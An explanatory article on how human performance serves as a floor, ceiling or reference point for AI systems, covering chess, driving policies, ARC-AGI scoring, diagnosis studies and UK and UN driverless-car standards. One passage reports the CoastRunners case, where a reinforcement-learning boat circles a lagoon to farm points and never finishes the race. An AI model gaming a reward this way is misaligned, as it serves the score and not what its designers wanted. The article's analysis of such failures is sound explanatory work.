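# Human performance as ceiling, floor or reference point for AI systems

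## What it means for human performance to be a ceiling, a floor or a reference point

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually judge them against humans, and the comparison can serve three purposes. Human performance is a *floor* when a system must at least match it to be accepted. A city might allow driverless taxis only if they crash no more often than taxis with drivers. Human performance is a *ceiling* when it is an upper limit, as on chess websites that weaken their programs so that a beginner has some chance of winning. It is a *reference point* when it serves only for comparison, without setting a minimum or a limit, as when a magazine prints a program's translation of a poem beside a human translator's for readers to compare.

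In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The test makes human behaviour the reference point because the machine's answers have to resemble a person's, correct or not.

In practice, the same measure of human performance can shift from one role to another. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions, and it can serve simply as a reference point. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that machine-learning researchers by convention call a problem solved once a system working alone beats the human baseline. This convention turns the baseline into a target. Kulveit and colleagues object that it steers developers towards replacing people, and would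 rather measure how much a person achieves together with the system.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object instead that human ability is too narrow a target. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He is good at chess only compared with other people, because a program that plays far better is no longer hard to write. Neither objection applies to human performance as a floor. A regulator can require a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver without treating human-like driving as the goal.

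### How a system comes by its behaviour

A *policy* is the rule a system or person uses to choose an action in each situation. A driver's policy might include braking whenever a ball rolls into the road. In many driving programs, the policy is a neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula that takes in the positions of nearby vehicles and outputs a probability for each possible action.

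*Imitation learning* trains a policy, here a neural network, on recordings of people. For each recorded situation, training adjusts the network to make the person's action more probable. After enough examples, the network does roughly what the people in the recordings would have done. A known weakness is that a small error can carry the system, such as a self-driving car, into a situation that nobody in the recordings faced. The network then has nothing to copy, and further errors accumulate.

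*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes *reinforcement learning* as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward, so it needs no examples of the right action. If the reward depends only on results, the system may settle on actions that no person has tried. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which the other players are copies of the system. The copies improve as the system does, so a program can go from random moves to expert ones without a human teacher, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did.

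An *alien policy* is one whose choices people would not make and cannot readily predict or explain. Such a policy may perform well or badly. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car whose only reward is for reaching its destination safely. The car may well learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, because the reward does not rule these out.

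Odd driving might do no harm among cars that share the same habits, and self-play can produce few accidents in such traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites a result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents from Gigaflow, a system for training drivers by self-play. Gigaflow's designers also tuned nine reward terms by hand to get natural-looking driving. In the simulated traffic, the policy met copies of itself, whereas real roads have people on them. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) write in *SPACeR* that reward-maximising policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans, and they count this among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

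### Good results and human-like behaviour

"It performs like a human" can describe a system's *outcomes*, such as crashes, deaths or games won, or its *human-likeness*, which is how closely its choices match those people make in the same situations. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between "human-level" and "human-like". A program that solves mathematical problems correctly by methods no person would use is human-level but not human-like. One that makes the mistakes people make, and is unsure where they are unsure, may be human-like even if it gets fewer answers right.

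Which of these matters depends on the task. Ying and colleagues argue that for judgements with no correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny or an act permissible, resemblance to people is the proper test, whereas in theorem proving, reproducing human errors may be counterproductive. They also show how easily a test of correctness can be mistaken for a test of resemblance. They gave questions from nine benchmarks (standard test sets for AI), most of them on social or moral judgement, to 117 people, who agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average, so a program with a perfect score would have differed from the people it was supposed to resemble.

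Chess allows a cleaner measurement, because websites record hundreds of millions of human games move by move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two co-authors (2020) tested whether a program weakened to human strength also plays human moves. They took Stockfish, then the computer world champion, and limited how many moves ahead it could search, which is the usual way of making it beatable. The weakened versions chose the move that the human had played in only 33 to 41% of positions, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. Weakening Stockfish made it lose more often but did not make its mistakes resemble those of weak players. Maia, which the same team trained to imitate the moves in human games, reached almost 53%. Because people of different strengths choose different moves, no program could come near 100% for players of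 every level, so Maia's figure is a better benchmark for human-like play than a perfect match.

Outcomes and human-likeness can therefore vary separately, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Choices close to people's | Choices unlike people's |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes better than people's** | An imagined driverless car that drives as an attentive person does, but never tires or looks at a phone | Stockfish at full strength |
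| **Outcomes no better than people's** | Maia, which aims for the move a club player would choose, blunders included | Stockfish weakened for beginners; a racing boat that never finishes |

The car in the table is superhuman in outcomes but ordinary in behaviour. It would outperform people only by doing the usual thing every time. The boat is the reverse. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes how a program controlling the boat was trained by reinforcement learning on the video game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along a racecourse. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never completed the course, yet the program scored on average 20% more than human players. That score would put it in the top row of the table, but the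 researchers wanted a boat that finishes races, and a high score is worth having only so far as it reflects what people wanted.

Cornelisse and colleagues measured both properties in driving. They ran policies through 10,000 short simulated scenes in which the other vehicles retraced paths that human drivers had taken, and counted the collisions each policy caused. They also scored realism, with a higher number meaning closer to recorded human driving. Pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes and scored 0.680. An imitation learner trained on 52 days of human driving was the most realistic, at 0.755, and caused collisions in 1.6%. A hybrid of self-play and 30 minutes of human driving scored 0.725 and caused collisions in 0.7%.

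So the most human-like driver was not the safest. Yet a little human-likeness did make self-play safer, plausibly because the surrounding traffic moved as people move. Where a system shares its surroundings with people, behaviour feeds back into outcomes, and a designer who measures only one of them can misread the other. (The collision rates are good for comparing the three policies with each other. They give no comparison with human drivers, since the replayed vehicles could not brake or swerve for anyone.)

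### Three kinds of ceiling

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. This can happen because imitation learning counts any departure from the recorded choice as an error, even if it is a better action that nobody in the data took.

How strictly imitation limits a system to human level is disputed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system trained by imitation may still exceed that level. A language model imitates almost everything people have written, rather than one person, and it can add fast search and software tools that no individual has. On that argument, the ceiling applies to single choices and much less to what a system can do by combining them. A system can also get past the ceiling by generating new data and checking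 them. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then produced a hundred million more by working with software that checks each step.

Human graders can also impose a ceiling, and switching to reinforcement learning does not remove it if the reward comes from human opinion. Suppose an expert marks a health program's advice as good or bad before anyone has followed it. Advice that is better than the expert realises gets a low mark, and training steers the program away from it. Silver and Sutton call this limit "impenetrable". They propose rewarding consequences instead. A health program would be rewarded based on resting heart rate and sleep, a tutor on exam results, and a cake recipe on the opinion of someone who has eaten the cake.

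But the boat in the lagoon shows the risk of leaving human judgement out. Its reward came directly from the game, and any human grader would have marked it down. OpenAI's researchers suggested at the time that human demonstrations, or a very small amount of human feedback, might have prevented the circling. Human judgement can therefore keep a system from doing something absurd as well as from discovering something better. Silver and Sutton partly concede this, proposing that users' feedback should adjust the reward as the system learns. They admit that this would still not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

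The remaining kind of ceiling is deliberate. The weakened chess program is a harmless case, and any program that has to pass for a person is another. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) points out that once a system exceeds people at a task, its designers must deliberately limit it if it is to pass Turing's test. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a much larger proposal on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes "relative to people". Safeguards would have to be in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This ceiling would be some distance above human performance and measured relative to it.

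Better data or a different reward may raise a ceiling that nobody chose, but an imposed ceiling stays until someone decides to raise it. Anyone who argues for raising it has to address the reason it was imposed.

### Several roles in one system

A designer can give human performance more than one role. The hybrid driver of Cornelisse and colleagues was rewarded for outcomes, gaining a point for reaching its destination and losing one for colliding or leaving the road. It was also subject to a *KL penalty*, which grows as a system's choices diverge from a given distribution, here the choices of a small imitation learner trained on human driving. When the penalty's weight is zero, the system can drive nothing like the imitator without being penalized for it, and raising the weight keeps its driving closer to the imitator's.

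The penalty acts as a soft ceiling on how far the hybrid's driving can stray from people's. The hybrid took 64 time steps on average to finish a scene, against 38 for pure self-play, because it kept longer distances and gave way at junctions. But only 2.0% of the collisions it caused exceeded 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for pure self-play. It also drove substantially better than the imitator it was penalised for departing from. Limiting how far a system's behaviour may stray from people's therefore does not necessarily limit how good its results can be.

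A regulator could apply all three to driverless taxis. The taxis might have to cause no more serious crashes per kilometre than human drivers (the floor) and avoid manoeuvres that would startle other road users (the ceiling), and their operator might have to publish journey times beside those of ordinary taxis (the reference point). The floor and the ceiling can conflict. A sudden swerve into an empty oncoming lane might prevent a crash but startle other drivers, so the regulator has to specify in advance which requirement takes priority.

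A designer can hardly settle such matters in the abstract. They depend on narrower questions, and the earlier answers constrain the later ones:

1. Which people form the comparison, and how should anyone measure them?
2. How good is good enough? For a driverless car the minimum could be the average driver or the "careful and competent" one that British law has in mind.
3. What evidence would show that a car meets the minimum, when serious crashes are rare?
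4. What might the car be doing that a crash rate hides?
5. When a program recommends a treatment that doctors would not have chosen, how can they tell an improvement from an error?
6. Should doctors' opinions or patients' outcomes decide whether a diagnosis was right?
7. Does the system compete with people or work alongside them? Games offer experience of both.
8. Should training reward resemblance to people, results, or some mixture?
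9. Who can check a system that is better at the task than its graders?
10. Should anyone cap how far a system may exceed people, and by what measure?
11. Given all that, which role should human performance play for this particular system?

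## Choosing which people to compare with and measuring them

A claim that a system is "human-level" is incomplete until it specifies which humans. AI companies often leave this out when they define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as broadly capable as a person. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, quote Google's definition, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and point out that such definitions could refer to the best human at each task, a random human, the average of all humans, or many people together.

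### Average people, practitioners, experts and teams

Take an invented test of 100 questions, each with five possible answers, on which an AI system scores 78. A large sample of people take the same test. The median person scores 62, and the top tenth starts at 81. When people answer in groups of five and the most popular answer counts, the groups score 85 on average. Someone could describe this system as "superhuman" and mean any of the following:

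| Claim | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It beats most people | Yes | 78 is above the median of 62 |
| It matches the top tenth | No | The top tenth starts at 81 |
| It beats five ordinary people who vote | No | They score 85 |

A group's most common answer can be more accurate than nearly all of its members because their mistakes differ. If five people each answer 62% of five-option questions correctly, independently of one another, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four options, the most common answer is right about 86% of the time, with ties broken at random. Real groups usually gain less because people tend to choose the same wrong answers.

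The right comparison depends on the decision. A clinic that would otherwise rely on one nurse should compare an AI system with one nurse, and a hospital where a panel discusses every difficult case should compare it with the panel.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The sample is meant to capture the full range of human ability, but also the knowledge that people typically gain through education. The framework would report what share of the sample a system outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system could be in the 99th percentile for reasoning and below the median for attention, which a single average would hide.

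An employer cares more about competent practitioners. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. So "a competent professional" can mean two different standards within one organisation.

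The difference between an average person's score and a panel's combined score has caused confusion over ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. At least two people solved each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, so humans as a group can solve all of it. The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post from 2025.

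Human scores on the first version of ARC-AGI vary even more widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly ARC-AGI competition, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes a separate study of 1,729 online crowd workers, who averaged 64% on a public set of tasks. For 99% of these public tasks, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the task solved it. A system that scored 80% on both sets would be well below the two testers but well above the average crowd worker.

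### Tools, time and help

People's performance also depends on what they can use. For example, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started each case with two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until it was ready to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model had the full case file and revealed only what the system requested. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of cases, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. Twenty-one doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases.

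The comparison was carefully matched in some ways. The doctors received the same opening sentences as MAI-DxO and questioned the same model, with no limit on time or on the number of tests. But they could not use search engines, language models or any other outside resource. All were generalists, who in practice might send such patients to a specialist. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, one of which is to challenge the leading diagnosis. The configuration that scored 85.5% runs several such panels and picks the best answer.

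The ban on searching was reasonable, since the cases are online and a doctor could have looked up the answer. But it means the 19.9% measures how often a generalist, working alone and from memory, can solve a case that a journal chose for its difficulty. The instruction to complete as many cases as possible may also have lowered the doctors' score; they spent 11.8 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues call the figure a "first-order approximation" and ask whether AI should be compared with an individual doctor or a hospital-like team.

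The system's lead over these doctors is too large to dismiss, as even the best of them reached only 41%. But the evidence doesn't support "four times as accurate as doctors" if that means doctors in ordinary practice, who can consult colleagues and textbooks and refer patients to specialists. Testing that claim would require unpublished cases, so that doctors could use their usual resources without finding the answer. It would also require some healthy patients, because the journal's cases include none and the study could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that is not there.

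### Numbers, pay and reporting

Readers can make this criticism of the Microsoft study because it describes its doctors in unusual detail. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines and applied it to 115 of them. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) list the failings that such reviews have found: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

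*HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a score for it. Only one stated how long people had to answer, and only one gave the screen resolution. Either the time limit or the resolution could determine whether a person correctly answers a question about a small detail in a photograph. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks developers to report any difference between the test people took and the one the model took. Developers without a human baseline must offer another way of interpreting the score.

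Small samples are least reliable for estimating performance at the extremes. In a group of ten, the top tenth is one person, and another group of ten would have a different top scorer. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest level, rather than the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

The precision of a score also depends on the number of questions. If the 100 questions in the invented test are a random sample of those the examiners could have asked, the system's 78 has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, a range that includes both the 81 and the 85. Comparing answers question by question would narrow the margin somewhat, since everyone took the same test, but a 3-point gap on 100 questions is still weak evidence that the system falls short of the top tenth. The 16-point lead over the median person is much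 stronger evidence that the system does better than that person.

Pay affects effort, sometimes in ways the designers did not intend. For the third version of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports paying participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game solved. A few participants skipped hard games to look for easy ones. The researchers excluded those sessions because they judged that the participants had misunderstood the incentive. The exclusion is defensible, but it makes the remaining sample more diligent than the public it came from.

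### Showing that a system is better, or at least no worse

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system reads scans as well as its radiologists. The radiologists read 1,000 scans and get 80% right. The system reads another 1,000 of similar difficulty and gets 79% right. A *superiority test* checks whether the data show that the system is more accurate than the radiologists. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether the data rule out the system being worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, say 5 percentage points.

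Both tests use the confidence interval for the difference, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. Here the observed difference is −1 and the 95% interval runs from −4.5 to +2.5 points.

- The whole interval is above −5, so the system is non-inferior at the 5-point margin.
- Part of it is below 0, so the system is not shown to be superior. With 84% right, it would have been, because the interval would have run from +0.6 to +7.4.
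- Part of it is below −3, so with a 3-point margin the same system would have failed.

If the hospital had used only 200 scans on each side and seen the same percentages, the interval would have run from −8.9 to +6.9. A study that small would probably miss a real difference of several points, and it would not establish non-inferiority at either margin, even though a press release could truthfully report "no significant difference" from the radiologists.

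The margin is a judgement about harm. Five points means that the hospital is willing to risk up to 50 additional misread scans in every 1,000, perhaps because the system is faster or because radiologists are scarce. It has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or it could simply pick whichever one the system passes. The interval above also treats the choice of scans as the only source of chance. If just three radiologists did the reading, it should be wider, since another three might have done better or worse. (For driverless cars the same logic needs far more data, because serious crashes are rare.)

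### ARC-AGI-3: human actions as the unit

Some benchmarks build the human baseline into the score. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out the controls, rules and goal. About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. Systems earn points for finishing levels in few actions compared with these people, which is meant to measure how efficiently the systems learn.

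For each level, let $h$ be the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if their number is even), and let $a$ be the number the system took. The official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) sets it out, computes

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A system that needs 20 actions where the median person needed 10 scores 25% for the level. A system that needs 100 actions scores 1%, and one that never finishes scores zero. Squaring the ratio of human to system actions sharply lowers the scores of inefficient systems, so a system that tries everything blindly scores close to zero.

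The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has five levels, so the weights add up to 15. If a system matches the human baseline on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the last, it scores (10 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 75%. If it never finishes the last level, it can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it took on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

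The 1.15 cap keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. A system gets the maximum for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the median person, and even halving the number of actions earns nothing more. In effect, the scoring rule sets a ceiling for each level slightly above human performance. Because no game can score above 100%, the extra credit can only make up for weaker levels in the same game.

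The phrase "median person" can also mislead, because each level's median excludes people who failed that level. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, lists every attempt at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. People solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A game entered the benchmark if at least two people solved it, so "100% solvable by humans" again describes the results of a panel. The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median because one lucky run could set the standard for everyone, and also raised the cap from 100% to 115%.

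When the benchmark came out, the best AI model scored 0.5%. The results that ARC Prize published on 4 December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, look very different:

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The columns differ in the *harness*, the software around the model. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Changing the harness can affect scores more than changing the reasoning effort. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard harness at its maximum reasoning setting and 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off. Constantin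 (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, describes a widely shared comparison of Astra's best result, 99.9%, with an older model's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without writing it down, and they had no scratch pad, so in that respect the developer's harness is arguably closer to the conditions people played under.

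### Scales normed on the whole population

A baseline of this kind has to start afresh with every new benchmark. Romero and colleagues propose permanent scales instead, one for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, anchored to the population of the whole world. If a share $p$ of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

$$L = -\log_B p.$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it, level 2 if one in a hundred can, and level 3 if one in a thousand can. "Above human level" then describes how rare an ability is. A system might handle level 4 questions in one field and only level 1 questions in another.

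Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so the researchers estimate $p$. They start with published results from sources such as PISA and TIMSS, two international school tests. They then give a language model a question, a description of the group tested and the share of that group who answered correctly. The model is asked to predict the share for humanity, taking into account age, schooling, language and what adults forget. To check the method, the researchers had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and they report low errors for the best versions. On the resulting scales, current AI stood higher relative to people on knowledge than on the other dimensions.

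The check covers only people who took the tests, so it cannot show that the language model is right about adults who left school at ten or never went. The claim to represent humanity depends on being right about them. Until someone tests these adults, the scales are better for ranking questions by difficulty than for estimating what fraction of the world's people could answer one.

### The dispute over using people as the yardstick

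Chollet's case for comparing AI with people starts from the idea that, with enough data, a developer can train a system to do almost any particular task, so a high score may reveal little about its ability to cope with something new. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, for which people are the best available standard. ARC Prize calls them "our only proof point of general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues add the practical reason that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some tasks that most people can do.

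Goldfeder and colleagues explicitly reject Chollet's view, arguing that human ability is too narrow to be the target. They accept human performance as a useful reference early in development, but argue that relying on it later confines testing to things people happen to do. Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any human task and learn useful tasks that no human can do. They would measure it by how fast a system picks up new skills.

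Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, objects that human brains are extremely general, since they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their answer seems right about people as they are, which is all a baseline can measure.

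Goldfeder and colleagues' own definition provides a better defence of human baselines. Nobody can tell whether a system exceeds people at every human task without measuring people. Measuring learning speed also requires a set of tasks and a standard for what counts as fast. ARC-AGI-3 provides both, testing how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games, which is close to what they ask for, and using human performance as the standard. They also leave open which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count.

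Their objection is much stronger once a system has passed the baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in OpenAI's harness, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Improvement had stopped raising the score long before that. ARC Prize does not call the model an AGI, because the games are closed-ended and much simpler than the real world. It is planning a fourth version that tests invention, but a median person's score seems hard to define for a problem that nobody has solved.

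A developer can still measure progress beyond that point by using the raw count without the comparison. For example, *VISTA* reports total actions on ARC-AGI-3 alongside the official score so that readers can distinguish runs with the same score.

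## Deciding how safe a driverless car must be

Driverless cars are the clearest case of human performance as a floor. During the long legal review that preceded Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, nobody argued that the cars' economic or social benefits would justify more road injuries. People disagreed about which human drivers the cars had to match, and whether they had to be much safer.

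The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, carried out that review and published their joint report in 2022. They had asked developers, insurers, road-safety groups and others to choose between three standards, which they ranked from most to least safe:

- Option A: as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- Option B: as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
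- Option C: safer, overall, than the average human driver

Option C permits the most, because the average includes people who drive drunk, half asleep or while disqualified. Suppose drivers in some country cause 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Impaired, distracted and disqualified drivers cover a tenth of those miles and cause 60 of the crashes. Everyone else causes 40 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 44 per 100 million. Option C would allow driverless cars that cause 99 crashes per 100 million miles. Option A would allow at most 44, and probably fewer, because some sober, alert drivers are not competent and careful.

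Option B is about blame, so it would excuse a driverless car that drives into someone running a red light, even if a careful driver might have seen the danger and braked. But read literally, it allows no at-fault crashes, and even careful drivers cause a few. B could therefore be stricter than A in that respect, despite its lower ranking.

Of the 89 responses, 24 favoured C, 22 favoured A and five favoured B. The other 38 proposed variations or something different. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre on the same types of road. Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for insurers, wanted driverless cars compared with a competent person driving a car that has the best driver-assistance systems. Others pointed out that a driverless bus should have to be as safe as other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole.

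The Law Commissions decided that the choice was political and belonged to ministers. But they insisted that the standard be measurable, so that a regulator could check it once the cars were in use and withdraw those that failed.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, the equipment that does all the driving in a driverless car. The draft's central requirement was that, "as a general concept", a system's safety must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", according to the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the approved rules keep this benchmark, so the UN in effect chose option A.

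The forum voted on the same rules twice, under two treaties with different legal force. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include Britain, Japan and the European Union. Members that apply the regulation must accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in another without further checks. News reports in June described the regulation as adopted, but it was still legally a draft in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified members of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. CTV News puts the membership at 62, so 13 objections would stop it. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

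Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. The regulation is not binding by itself, but each member is expected to begin turning some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

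Neither regulation defines "competent and careful" as a crash rate. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer, monitoring after release and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard. They could compare the system with a reference driver, check it for particular behaviours, or do both, and no approach would count as better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with quite different evidence, and the minimum level of safety in practice will depend on how much the approving authorities demand.

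### Britain's draft standard

The Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. On 17 June 2026 the government proposed choosing "equivalent" and invited comments until 9 September.

*Automated vehicles* gives the government's reasons for choosing careful and competent driving as the standard: careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones, the standard matches the UN rules, and British law already applies it to human drivers. The government argues against a higher standard because nobody had defined one, and many of the behaviours that respondents suggested for it were the same as those they had suggested for careful and competent driving. It adds that demanding more than the UN rules would slow approvals and so delay the safety benefits.

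The argument that a higher standard would be hard to define is weak, since the government concedes that those it consulted produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. A higher standard could easily be stated as a number, such as half the crash rate of careful drivers. The government rejected numerical targets because too few driverless cars operate in Britain to show whether they meet one, and because crash statistics are available only after a car is on the road. These are better objections, but they apply equally to measuring whether cars meet the standard the government chose.

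The draft focuses instead on behaviour, with ten principles that include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The tenth says that any human drivers used for comparison should be "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", which at least specifies who is in the baseline. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

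The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, where 84 members of the public discussed the standard. Half the groups were drivers and half were non-drivers. The share who called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards, mostly because people who had been unsure made up their minds. The share who said no fell only from 17.2% to 10.7%.

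The sample was not representative, and the increase depended on how the organisers explained the phrase. They showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving. Participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood this, and most rejected the average driver as too low a standard. They still disagreed about how high the benchmark was. Some thought it described the top 5% of drivers, while one participant thought half of all drivers met it.

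The researchers recommend telling the public that the benchmark matches "the very best drivers". The government describes a lower standard, since an average that excludes drunk and distracted drivers still includes many ordinary ones. The workshops are therefore better evidence of support for a demanding standard than for the one Britain may end up applying.

### What waiting costs

The argument for a low floor is that a high one would also lead to deaths, by delaying cars that are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, are among its best-known advocates. Their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, examines the harm of waiting for nearly perfect cars. In the Law Commissions' summary, cars only 5 to 10% safer than people would save some lives immediately and many more as the technology improved. Britain's motor industry association likewise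 warned that too high a standard would cause "needless casualties", though its members stand to gain from early sales.

A small model shows what the argument depends on. Imagine a country where 2,000 people a year would die on the roads if humans did all the driving. In any year, driverless cars save

$$2{,}000 \times s \times r$$

lives, where $s$ is their share of the driving and $r$ is how much safer they are per mile than the average driver. Suppose $s$ is 5% in the first year after release and rises by 5 percentage points a year. Suppose also that $r$ starts at 10% and rises by 10 points a year, up to 90%, whether or not the cars have been released. Early release then saves 10 lives in year 1 and 900 in year 10.

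The table compares this with waiting, and with a case where the cars are worse than expected, so that $r$ starts at −20% and rises at the same rate.

| Safety in year 1 | Policy | First year on the road | Net lives saved in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% safer | Release at once | 1 | 3,750 |
| 10% safer | Wait until 80% safer | 8 | 530 |
| 20% more dangerous | Release at once | 1 | 2,200 |
| 20% more dangerous | Wait until 10% safer | 4 | 1,400 |
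| 20% more dangerous | Release at once, ban after two years | 1 | −40 |

In the first two rows, waiting leads to 3,220 more deaths. Fewer than half of these, 1,400, occur during the seven years of waiting. The rest occur later, because cars released in year 8 do only 5% of the driving that year, while cars released early would have been doing 40%.

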